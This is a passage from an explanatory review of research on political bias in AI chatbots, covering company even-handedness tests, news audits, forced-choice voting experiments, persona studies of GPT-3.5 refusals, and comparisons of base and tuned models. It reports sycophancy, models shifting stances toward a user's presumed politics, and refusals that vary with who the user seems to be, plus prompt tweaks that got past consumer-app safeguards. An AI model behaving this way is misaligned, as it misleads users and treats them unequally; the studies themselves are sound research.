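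Both companies used their own models as graders, and each grader was also one of the models under test. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness for 92 per cent of a sample of pairs. Human graders had agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise. Agreement between models doesn't rule out bias, however, because two graders that shared a political lean would agree on the answers they both misjudged. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude also marked down some pairs in which both sides got helpful answers but one answer was clearly more persuasive, and it seemed to give more weight to such differences than GPT-5 did.

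To its credit, Anthropic ranked two competitors above its own models, although by tiny margins, and published its prompts and the grader's instructions so that others could repeat the test. Fortune (2025) thought that Anthropic's efforts went well beyond marketing. OpenAI's post gives only examples of its questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Perceived slant is not the same as unequal help, but partisanship is a poor explanation for a perception that both groups share.

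Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports newer results from the company's even-handedness test. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent, up from 94.9 for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories that argue a position and requests to persuade the user. These figures come from tests without a system prompt, so they suggest the newer model can be even-handed without being told to. The 2025 scores for Claude came from tests with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed.

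Part of the gain may be specific to Anthropic's own test questions. Anthropic published them in November 2025, and the new model's knowledge extends to June 2026, so the questions, or discussions of them, could have been in its training text. A company that tests every model on the same set will also naturally work on what that set measures. Testing the model on new pairs written by someone else would show how much of the improvement carries over to other questions.

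### The Washington Post's short answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions designed by researchers, on issues such as the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy. It turned personalisation off and asked for 30-word answers. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite gives the share of answers in each category, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* names the model versions.

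| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 gave only one purely right-leaning answer, which made up 3 per cent of its total. Every figure in the table is consistent with a set of 30 questions. If that was the number, the results are less precise than they seem. Grok's left lean would be 12 left-leaning answers against 10 right-leaning ones, which is no evidence of a lean, while GPT-5.5's would be 24 against 1, which is very hard to attribute to chance.

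A 30-word limit pushes a chatbot towards picking a side because it leaves little room for a second argument. The limit can't be the whole explanation, however, because Gemini fitted both sides into 93 per cent of its answers, and the other models could have done the same. Google told the Post that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses. Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. The other four companies didn't respond to the Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI.

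The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. A chatbot that sticks to the evidence would appear to lean left. The objection is reasonable for questions with factual answers, but it applies less easily to the death penalty, which most Americans support and which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against. It also doesn't apply to single-payer healthcare, which GPT-5.5 backed.

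These results seem hard to reconcile with the companies' own tests. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. That estimate includes responses about subjects such as recipes and homework, so the figure for political answers must be higher. Anthropic found that about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude concern politics or social issues, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). If ChatGPT's traffic is similar, OpenAI's estimate implies at most about one biased answer in every 575 political ones, whereas the Post's reporter found only left-leaning arguments in four out of five.

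The results differ partly because the Post picked hot-button questions, capped the length of answers and tested a later model. The tests also measure different things. Anthropic's paired prompts tell the chatbot which side to argue for, so they test whether it helps both sides equally on request, whereas the Post's questions left the side open and tested what it does by default. Claude could therefore earn a high even-handedness score and still give only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its short answers. It did so even though Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7, the previous version, to acknowledge opposing perspectives.

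### Does forced choice reveal a leaning or create one?

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo went further than the Post by telling models to name one candidate. Its team, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governorships, and told them not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10 per cent of races.

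The team had sent these prompts through the API, the interface that software developers use. ChatGPT and Grok both declined to recommend anyone when the team asked the same question in their consumer apps. OpenAI objected that the test therefore didn't reflect people's experience of ChatGPT. It had already made a similar complaint in 2025 about tests such as the Political Compass, which often rely on multiple-choice questions. It said these tests cover only a small part of everyday use and miss how bias appears in realistic conversations.

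In the Brookings test, ChatGPT rejected both a claim about universal basic income and its opposite. This is a good example for critics of forced choice, because a chatbot with no consistent position still has to answer, and its answer may depend on the wording.

If the format had forced GPT-6.1 Sol into arbitrary answers, those answers should have been scattered between the parties or roughly followed the order of the names. Instead, it showed a 97 per cent preference for one party across hundreds of races, and the obvious explanation is a leaning towards Democrats. Tapan Parikh also says that simple changes to the prompt got past the safeguards in the consumer apps, and that the recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones. IBTimes UK gives no figures for this, but if it holds up, OpenAI's objection is much weaker.

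Forced choice can reveal which way a model leans, but little about how strongly. Suppose that in every race a model gives the Democrat's name a 52 per cent chance of coming next in its answer and the Republican's 48 per cent. If it always outputs the more likely name, it will endorse the Democrat every time, just as a model with a 99 to 1 preference would. A small lean that would hardly show in a long answer can therefore look like complete partisanship.

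The Princeton test of ChatGPT users gives some idea of what happens when the chatbot isn't forced to choose. ChatGPT rarely named a better match, but when it did, it usually favoured a Democrat. This lean is in the same direction as in Convovo's result but appeared far less often.

How much the difference matters in practice depends partly on how many people ask for a recommendation. Anthropic found such requests in only 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But a Pew Research Center survey cited by IBTimes UK found that 8 per cent of American adults used chatbots for election information, and that 40 per cent of those, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted help deciding how to vote. Both figures can be right, since someone may ask about an election only once in hundreds of conversations. Tapan Parikh is more worried about general conversations, such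 as those about which issues matter most. He thinks the same biases will come up there, but a forced endorsement can't test that.

Forced choice is the wrong way to measure refusals, because the instruction to choose is meant to prevent them. Models sometimes refuse anyway. At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Tapan Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with web search off. The OpenAI model picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok refused in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three, so its earlier Republican lean did not appear.

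Grok's lean therefore seems to have depended on what it found on the web. With search on, it cited the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent. The company's tuning may also have contributed to the 92 per cent figure, because the model generated its own search terms. Grok's searches were more often about immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while the OpenAI model's were more often about healthcare and abortion.

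### Why the origin stays open

Tapan Parikh concluded that the OpenAI model's preference was mostly fixed before it searched and was "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training. The run without search supports this. But pretraining and every later stage of tuning change the same weights, so this narrows the origin only to training as a whole and doesn't show whether the feedback data or a reward model was responsible.

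The strongest grade of going beyond the feedback data requires that the data contain no politics, and the companies' own accounts rule that out for current versions of Claude and probably of ChatGPT. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching written character traits. One of the traits is answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", and others mention abortion, gun control and political parties. OpenAI says that it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. If an audit finds that these chatbots still lean, they do so despite feedback that was meant to prevent it.

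Such a lean could be left over from pretraining or a side effect of feedback on something else. The same ambiguity affects chatbots whose owners want them to be conservative. Gab says that it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers to the Post were purely left-leaning, which nobody at Gab is likely to have asked for. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many topics because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. If xAI did use their outputs, Grok could have picked up the effects of another company's feedback without xAI's raters ever rewarding them. The Decoder also notes that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Elon Musk's public views, and infers that someone intervened on that topic. A single chatbot may thus combine inherited and deliberate leanings,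 and an audit would count both in the same way.

Liu and colleagues have the best-controlled data of any of these audits, and they can reject the idea that the Chinese models refuse criticism because they mistake it for organising. Three explanations remain for why the refusals extend so widely. Developers may restrict too much on purpose, because regulators punish them for restricting too little. The models may have learned the pattern from their training text, which includes state media. Or safety training about other harms may have made the models refuse political requests too, which would be generalisation beyond the feedback data. All three predict that a model will refuse to help with a petition in Shanghai, so the researchers, who observed only the refusals, cannot distinguish between them.

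An auditor with access to a model from before and after tuning could run the matched pairs on both versions to see whether the gap was already there. Users of ChatGPT and Claude get only the tuned versions. Llama 3.1 is more accessible, and Tam's work on it includes measurements inside the model.

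## Experiments that vary who the user seems to be

An audit with matched pairs changes the politician and keeps the user the same. Other experiments repeat a request word for word and change only what the chatbot knows about the user. They can show whether a chatbot that treats every politician alike still helps some users more than others because of the users' politics, which matched pairs would miss.

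In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (the Chargers are an American football team from Los Angeles), Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested whether a chatbot's refusals depend on who the user seems to be. To their knowledge, nobody had studied this before. They ran the experiment in June 2024 on GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the figures describe a past version of ChatGPT.

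### How GPT-3.5 responded to different users

Each conversation began with a persona, a short biography that the user seemed to offer as their own. GPT-3.5 wrote five biographies for each group, so that they would reflect its own associations with that group. Some declared the user to be a liberal or a conservative. The others introduced men or women, people from four ethnic groups, people in three age ranges, or fans of each National Football League (NFL) team. There were 215 biographies in total.

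A request followed the biography. Thirty requests were left-leaning and 30 right-leaning, on issues that divide Americans. Most were extreme, such as requests for a policy of disarming all police officers immediately or of arming all teachers. Another 45 were for "censored information", meaning help with things that OpenAI's usage policies prohibited, such as making a fake online account look legitimate. Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some personas and granted for others in a trial run. This makes differences between users easier to detect, but the resulting refusal rates are for borderline requests and are weak evidence about ordinary ones.

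They sent each request ten times for each biography, for a total of more than 225,000 queries, and labelled the replies in two ways. GPT-4o judged whether a reply did what the user had asked, so a change of subject counted as a refusal. A stricter classifier looked for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". GPT-3.5 used more of these phrases when a conversation had no biography, but it didn't refuse more often overall. The stricter classifier alone would have wrongly suggested that GPT-3.5 refuses less often when users introduce themselves.

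By GPT-4o's count, GPT-3.5 refused 44 per cent of right-leaning requests from conservative personas and 76 per cent of the same requests from liberal ones. It refused 68 per cent of left-leaning requests from conservative personas and 40 per cent from liberal ones. The difference was much larger for some requests. GPT-3.5 refused to write a policy on arming teachers in 37 of 50 attempts for liberal personas and in none for conservative ones.

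Averaged over the two kinds of political request, the refusal rate was similar for conservatives (56 per cent) and liberals (58 per cent), but the user's apparent politics affected which kind the chatbot would help with. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, the usual term for a chatbot's tendency to match its answers to the user's views.

The users' stated politics made no significant difference to the overall refusal rate for censored information (p = 0.18), but they had a highly statistically significant effect on which of those requests GPT-3.5 refused. It must have refused liberals more often on some requests and conservatives more often on others, with the differences roughly cancelling out. This may be partly because the category included some political content, such as a request for arguments that one gender is superior to another.

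### Guardrail conservatism

The other personas didn't declare their politics, so Li and colleagues measured whether GPT-3.5 treated them more like conservatives or liberals. For each persona, they listed the refusal rate for every request and compared that list with the average lists for the two political groups. A persona's "guardrail conservatism" is its list's correlation with the conservative list minus its correlation with the liberal list. The score for a whole group, such as women, is the average over its five personas.

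An invented case with four requests shows how this works. The numbers are refusals out of ten attempts.

| Request | Conservatives | Liberals | A football fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm all teachers | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Ban all handguns | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Find a stranger's medical records | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Make a fake account look real | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The fan's refusals have a correlation of 0.98 with the conservatives' and 0.59 with the liberals', so the fan's score is the difference, 0.39. On these four requests, a persona with exactly the conservative pattern would score 0.53 and one with exactly the liberal pattern would score −0.53. The chatbot therefore treats the fan much like a conservative. Both correlations are positive because the chatbot often refuses the request for medical records, whoever makes it.

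Guardrail conservatism is a correlation, so it does not depend on the overall number of refusals. If the chatbot refused the fan one more time on every request, the score would still be 0.39. The score measures whose pattern a user's refusals resemble, and a user with any score could be getting a lot of help or very little.

In the real data, scores rose with age, and men scored higher than women. White personas were the most conservative of the four ethnic groups and Black personas the most liberal. These differences match how these groups tend to vote in the United States.

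The scores also seemed to track finer political differences. The Cuban-American persona scored −0.054, while the other four Latino personas scored between −0.212 and −0.280. In a 2020 survey, 58 per cent of Cuban-American voters identified with the Republican party, whereas most other Hispanic voters leaned Democratic. Among the Asian-American personas, the Vietnamese-American one had the highest score (−0.132). In another survey, Vietnamese Americans were the only Asian group with a Republican majority.

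Li and colleagues compared each football team's score with the political make-up of its real fans. The correlation was 0.42 (p = 0.02), so fans' politics accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in scores between teams. GPT-3.5 treated Dallas Cowboys fans, who are among the most conservative in the league, much like users who said they were conservative.

### Did GPT-3.5 infer the users' politics?

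Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 appeared to infer a likely ideology from each biography and adjust its refusals to fit. The evidence supports this well for personas who declared their politics, where the differences were about 30 points. For the other personas, the evidence varies a lot between groups.

The Vietnamese-American result is the weakest. The one Vietnamese-American persona scored only 0.017 above the Japanese-American one, while the two Mexican-American personas differed from each other by 0.054. If two biographies from the same group can differ by three times as much, the Vietnamese-American lead means very little. The Cuban-American persona's lead of 0.158 over the next Latino persona is stronger evidence, but it also rests on a single biography, and something in it other than ethnicity could explain the gap.

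A bigger problem is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the biographies, put politics into some that were supposed to convey only ethnicity or gender. One Mexican-American persona advocates for immigrant rights and ends the introduction with "¡Si se puede!", a slogan of the farmworkers' movement. A Black persona is an artist who explores social justice. A woman works in environmental science and leads community clean-ups, while a man writes software, hikes and bakes bread. When GPT-3.5 treated these women as more liberal than these men, it may have been reacting to the environmentalism. That would still be an inference about politics, but from a much more obvious clue than gender.

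The football biographies seem less political. The one that Li and colleagues print for a Chargers fan mentions a former star player, the fan's team clothing and his Sundays, and nothing resembling a political cause. This makes the football correlation the best evidence that GPT-3.5 could infer politics from an innocuous detail. However, the correlation is only moderately strong, and fans of different teams live in different places, so the model may have been responding to the city instead of the team. Los Angeles and New York each have two teams, which helps a little in separating these explanations. In both cities, the team with the more Republican fans got the higher score, but this would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

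The number of comparisons weakens some results too. The main analysis tested four kinds of identity against three kinds of request, and with twelve tests a common correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.004. The differences between men and women, with p-values of 0.01 and 0.02, would not meet that threshold. The tests also included no term for the individual biography, although the same five biographies represented each group in every request, and asking more questions does not enlarge that small sample.

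GPT-3.5 refused Chargers fans more often than any other team's fans for all three kinds of request, which is the finding in the paper's title. Compared with Philadelphia Eagles fans, it refused them 10 per cent more on left-leaning requests, 7 per cent more on right-leaning ones and 5 per cent more on censored information. This pattern is not political, because if the model had treated Chargers fans as liberals or conservatives, it should have refused them more on one side and less on the other. The researchers suggest that the team's city, name or fanbase might be responsible. The result could also come from chance variation in the five biographies, since two sets that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same prompt for the same ethnic group could get significantly different refusal rates for censored information.

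If the football correlation is real, it comes close to political generalisation. OpenAI is unlikely to have written a rule about Cowboys fans, and raters probably saw few conversations in which a Cowboys fan asked for a policy on guns. The link between the team and conservatism would have come from the pretraining text, and the habit of going along with the user from somewhere else, quite possibly the feedback. But outsiders can't search GPT-3.5's feedback data, and the refusals could have come from a separate filter, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment provides no evidence that a reward model in particular was responsible.

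### Guessing a user's views and agreeing with them

In sycophantic refusal, as Li and colleagues describe it, the chatbot must first connect the user with a political position, which requires knowledge of who believes what, and then adapt its answer to that position. Raters could easily have taught a chatbot the second step. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) summarises the usual explanation that raters tend to prefer agreeable answers and the model generalises from their choices.

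The conservative and liberal biographies in the GPT-3.5 experiment state some of the user's political opinions and leave others to be guessed. In one, a conservative user says she believes in defending the rights of the unborn. If GPT-3.5 refused her request for a policy of unrestricted abortion, it was siding with an opinion she had stated. Her biography doesn't mention guns, so GPT-3.5 would have to guess her view to treat her differently on arming teachers.

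Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effects of a user's identity and opinion in 13 newer models. Each model wrote a short opinion on a news item, such as the effects of stricter air quality standards. In one condition, it also received a profile of the user based on one of nine political types from a Pew Research Center study. In another, it received the user's opinion about the news instead, and in a third, it received both. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the stance of each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

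The profile alone shifted all 13 models towards the views one would expect the user to hold. But the models that moved most in response to a profile tended to move least in response to a stated opinion (correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, gave answers that differed by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing profiles, but when users stated an opinion, its answers moved slightly away from it. Llama 3.3 responded more to opinions (10.3 points) than to profiles (4.6 points). A test in which users only state their opinions would have detected almost no sycophancy in Kimi.

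Sometimes the models' answers shifted toward the user's profile even when the user contradicted it. When a user with the profile of a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi's answers moved 6.9 points to the right, and those of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b moved by almost the same amount. The models seem to have been following a stereotype rather than agreeing with the user, who had just argued the opposite.

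These profiles signalled the user's politics much more openly than a football team does. One describes its group as older and "Republican-aligned", so the model only had to infer a policy position from a party. The model was also told that it was writing for a user with this background and should give an opinion, which could reasonably be read as a request to write something the user would like. Fu and colleagues left refusals out of their stance scores, so their results are evidence that newer models adapt their stances to a user's presumed politics, but not that they adapt their refusals.

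### Refusals in newer chatbots

No one appears to have repeated the football experiment on a newer model. Later studies show that refusals can still depend on who is asking, but the effect is uneven and doesn't always favour the user's own side.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals, where a model turns down something it should have helped with, for users with different demographic profiles. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Newer models mostly refused less than older ones from the same family, though Google's Gemma was an exception. Some of what Li and colleagues saw may therefore have shrunk simply because chatbots now refuse less. Persona effects remained, however, for some groups defined by race, gender or religion.

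Timoneda directly tested the effect of a user's political identity in 7,500 conversations with six current systems. He scripted users who were identical except for their political identity, which they revealed in small talk at the start. The user then asked about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or pineapple on pizza, and pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted stating no position as a refusal, even if the chatbot discussed the subject at length. This definition is broader than refusing to write a policy, so the refusal rates aren't comparable with those for GPT-3.5.

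On abortion, the systems behaved in four different ways:

- OpenAI's GPT answered everyone and sided with each user.
- Gemma refused to take a position with anyone.
- Grok sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.
- Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost nobody else.

GPT shows the same sycophancy as GPT-3.5, but without the refusals. Claude's behaviour is stranger, because its willingness to answer depended on the user's politics, yet it didn't adopt conservatives' views when it answered them. A chatbot can therefore react to a user's politics without being sycophantic, so uneven refusals alone are not evidence of sycophancy. Anthropic trains Claude to sound neither liberal nor conservative and has no obvious reason to want it to reveal its position only to strong conservatives, so this pattern is more likely to be a side effect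 of training than a deliberate rule. Feedback about politics could still have caused that side effect.

The pizza question served as a control, and every system went along with the user's taste. The systems that held back on abortion could therefore accommodate users, but something in their training or settings kept them from doing so on that topic. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave much the same answer whatever the user's political identity.

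In the abortion conversations, the user later asked about gun control, which hadn't come up before. This is the most direct test of whether a chatbot extends a user's politics from one issue to another, and only Grok carried its accommodation over to the new topic. Grok's pattern wasn't stable across versions, since the older Grok 3 had accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion.

### Chatbots that remember the user

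A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can have much the same effect as a five-sentence user biography placed before a question, though few people open with one.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, told ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) a user's views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, but not the user's party or any views on immigration or energy. They stored this information either in ChatGPT's memory or in its custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves. Then they opened new conversations and asked broad questions, such as what three things would improve America. ChatGPT's suggestions for the user with Republican views in the custom instructions included finishing the border barriers and reforming immigration, while those for the user with Democratic views included investing in clean energy and reforming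 elections.

In this study, ChatGPT seems to have inferred a whole political outlook from four opinions. The study is small, with eight questions and mostly one answer to each, so chance will explain some of the differences, but the answers about improving America and the world mostly differed in the expected direction. Answers about scientific news and the effects of climate change hardly varied, which suggests that the user's politics mattered more when the question invited recommendations.

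Real users reveal less about themselves. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for whatever they liked for two weeks, making about 90 queries each. Two models then explained policies on ten political topics, once with access to the student's conversations and once without. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, without knowing which version they were reading. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average, but ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics.

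This fits the idea that a chatbot must work out a user's politics before it can mirror them, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers couldn't randomly assign how easy a student's politics were to infer, and students who talk about politics with a chatbot may differ from the rest in other ways. The same study shows why such experiments need a control with irrelevant material. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, using scenarios adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Llama 4 Scout became 15 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the person asking when the request followed unrelated conversations that contained no details about any user. Some of the apparent response to the user may therefore come from simply having earlier text in the conversation.

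A summary of the user can influence a model more than the conversations behind it. In the advice tests, a short memory profile raised this kind of agreement by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 12 for the full conversations, and by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2. The profile had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. The method for producing the profiles came from earlier work by others, because companies don't offer their memory features through the API.

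Memory can also affect which evidence users see. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models short memories about a user and had them answer questions about the 2026 midterm elections from a fixed set of search results. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the cited sources to the right. So did a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media, which also raised the share of citations to misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. The second memory named no party, so the models may again have guessed the user's politics. They could equally have avoided mainstream outlets because the user distrusted them, which would shift citations to the right if the remaining sources in the search results leaned that way.

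## Comparisons of the same model before and after tuning

The audits and persona experiments tested finished chatbots, so they couldn't show whether tuning created a political lean or the base model already had it. Researchers can test this more directly by asking a base model and its tuned version the same questions. Both versions learned from the same pretraining text, so any difference in their answers comes from something in tuning. Some developers also publish the versions in between, which lets researchers see at which stage the answers changed.

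### The trouble with questioning a base model

Base models often continue a political question without answering it. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and five base models. He added phrases such as "I select the answer:" to get the models to choose an option, and used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the options. Still, 42 per cent of the base models' replies were unusable, compared with 11 per cent of the chatbots'. When Rozado checked a sample of the matches himself, he agreed with GPT-3.5 on 93 per cent of the chatbots' replies but only 56 per cent of the base models'.

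In Rozado's study, most tests placed the chatbots left of centre and the base models near the centre. This difference could mean that tuning created the lean, but the base models' scores were also almost indistinguishable from those of a fake model that chose its answers at random. A score near the centre can come from consistently moderate answers or from answers with no consistent political position. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive for this reason. Most of the chatbots he tested also had no matching base model in the study.

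Incoherence in the base model can produce an apparent political shift when no opinion has changed. Suppose a base model answers at random 60 per cent of the time, and picks the left-leaning of two options 70 per cent of the time when it does respond to the question. Overall, it picks the left-leaning option 58 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5). If tuning only teaches it to respond to every question, that figure rises to 70 per cent, and the comparison shows a 12-point shift to the left.

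Rozado mentions this possibility. He also mentions that raters may reward cultural norms that aren't explicitly political and that the model may extend those norms to politics, which would be political generalisation. He can't distinguish between the two explanations with his tests.

In a later study, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, relied less on multiple choice. He had models write policy recommendations and comments about public figures, which a base model can do more naturally, and measured the political lean of the text in three ways:

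- whether its vocabulary was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress
- whether GPT-4o-mini judged the recommendations to be left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning
- how positive the text was about 290 political figures

On all three measures, the base models leaned mildly left and the chatbots leaned further left. He also repeated standard political tests, and the base models again scored near the centre.

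Of these measures, the comments about public figures are the most similar to the complaints about Trump and Biden. Chatbots wrote more positively about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones, and the base models showed the same asymmetry much more weakly. Some of the unequal treatment of politicians may therefore come from pretraining. It is hard to say how much tuning adds because, as Rozado points out, the incoherence of a base model's text could make its lean look weaker than it is.

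### Matching models with survey respondents

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option's letter. These probabilities can be measured even when a base model's written reply would be incoherent or irrelevant. The researchers then compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

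Their score measures how closely a model's spread of answers matches a group's, with 1 being a perfect match. For each question, they calculate how far probability would have to move along the scale of options to turn one spread into the other. They divide this distance by the largest possible one and subtract the result from 1. Suppose there are four options, everyone in the group says "a great deal", and the model puts all its probability on the next option, "a fair amount". The distance is one step out of a possible three, so the score is about 0.67.

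These are the average scores for conservatives and liberals, with each company's base models above their tuned relatives:

| Model | Match with conservatives | Match with liberals | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.715 | 0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
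| ada (base) | 0.810 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.707 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| j1-grande (base) | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.008 |

Santurkar and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's tuned models moved towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, while AI21's tuned model behaved much like a base model. The scores only partly fit this conclusion. The small text-ada-001 did not move towards liberals relative to ada, while AI21's model moved towards them by 0.022, more than either text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 moved relative to davinci. The researchers also had to classify the models from incomplete public descriptions, and they warn that j1-grande may itself have been tuned somewhat.

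All of these political shifts are small on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's tuned models also matched both conservatives and liberals less well than the base models did, and this change was larger. For text-davinci-003, at least, this was partly because its answers had become more uniform than those of any group of people, including Democrats. It typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 per cent.

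The groups that OpenAI's models moved towards resemble the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT. The models may have learned their raters' opinions, in which case the shift wouldn't go beyond the feedback data. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for its commercial models. Their results also provide little evidence about refusals. The tuned models chose the survey's refusal option as rarely as 1 or 2 per cent of the time, although developers train such models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

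### More feedback, stronger opinions on both sides

A comparison is more informative when the amount of tuning varies, because a real effect should usually grow with more tuning. Perez and colleagues (2022) compared models with different amounts of RLHF in *Discovering Language Behaviors With Model-Written Evaluations*, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*. The models came in seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A language model wrote large sets of statements that, for example, a liberal or a conservative would agree with, and people checked a sample. The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with the statements.

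Models with more RLHF agreed more with both liberal and conservative statements, but the increase was larger for liberal ones, so the net shift was to the left. The models also agreed more with both Christian and atheist statements. This looks partly like a growing tendency to say yes, which would be unsurprising in models that raters had rewarded for being helpful. But that alone wouldn't explain why agreement with liberal statements grew more.

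Astral Codex Ten suggests that raters rewarded nice, helpful answers on many subjects, and the models learned to answer every question as a nice, helpful person would. If the pretraining text associates such people with certain political or religious views, the models would adopt those views even though no rater asked for them. This would be political generalisation, possibly even at the no-politics grade. However, the blog presents this as a theory and doesn't describe any search of the feedback data that could support it.

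Perez and colleagues also gave the models thousands of invented user biographies, each followed by a question such as whether the government should be bigger or smaller. Larger models sided with the user more often, but RLHF made hardly any difference. This weakens the usual explanation that chatbots agree with users because raters prefer agreeable answers. A base model could learn the same habit from pretraining text, where people who introduce themselves as conservative probably tend to go on to express conservative opinions. It is less clear whether the same holds for refusals, since the questions offered only two options.

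### Example answers or preference training?

RLHF combines training on example answers with training on preferences, so comparing a model only before and after tuning can't show which of the two changed a stance. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them repeatedly during tuning. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. The models wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

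In the first stage, the models learned to imitate example answers from one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model generated. A small Llama model's answers on immigration became 38 percentage points more neutral after training on WildChat, and nearly all of this shift happened in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca instead, the model's neutrality barely changed and its support for immigration rose by 15 points. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions in general, so any political effect was probably unintended.

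Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular sets of preference comparisons, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a frozen copy of the starting model. They report that none of these methods changed the models' stances much, which they plausibly attribute to the data. In most of the comparisons, the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style, so the models could learn little about politics from them.

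Their own climate change figures fit this summary less well. On one of the two sets, support rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had added on immigration. If comparisons that mostly contrast style can shift a stance by that much, this could be political generalisation. However, some pairs did differ in stance, and a few of those on climate change might be enough to cause the shift.

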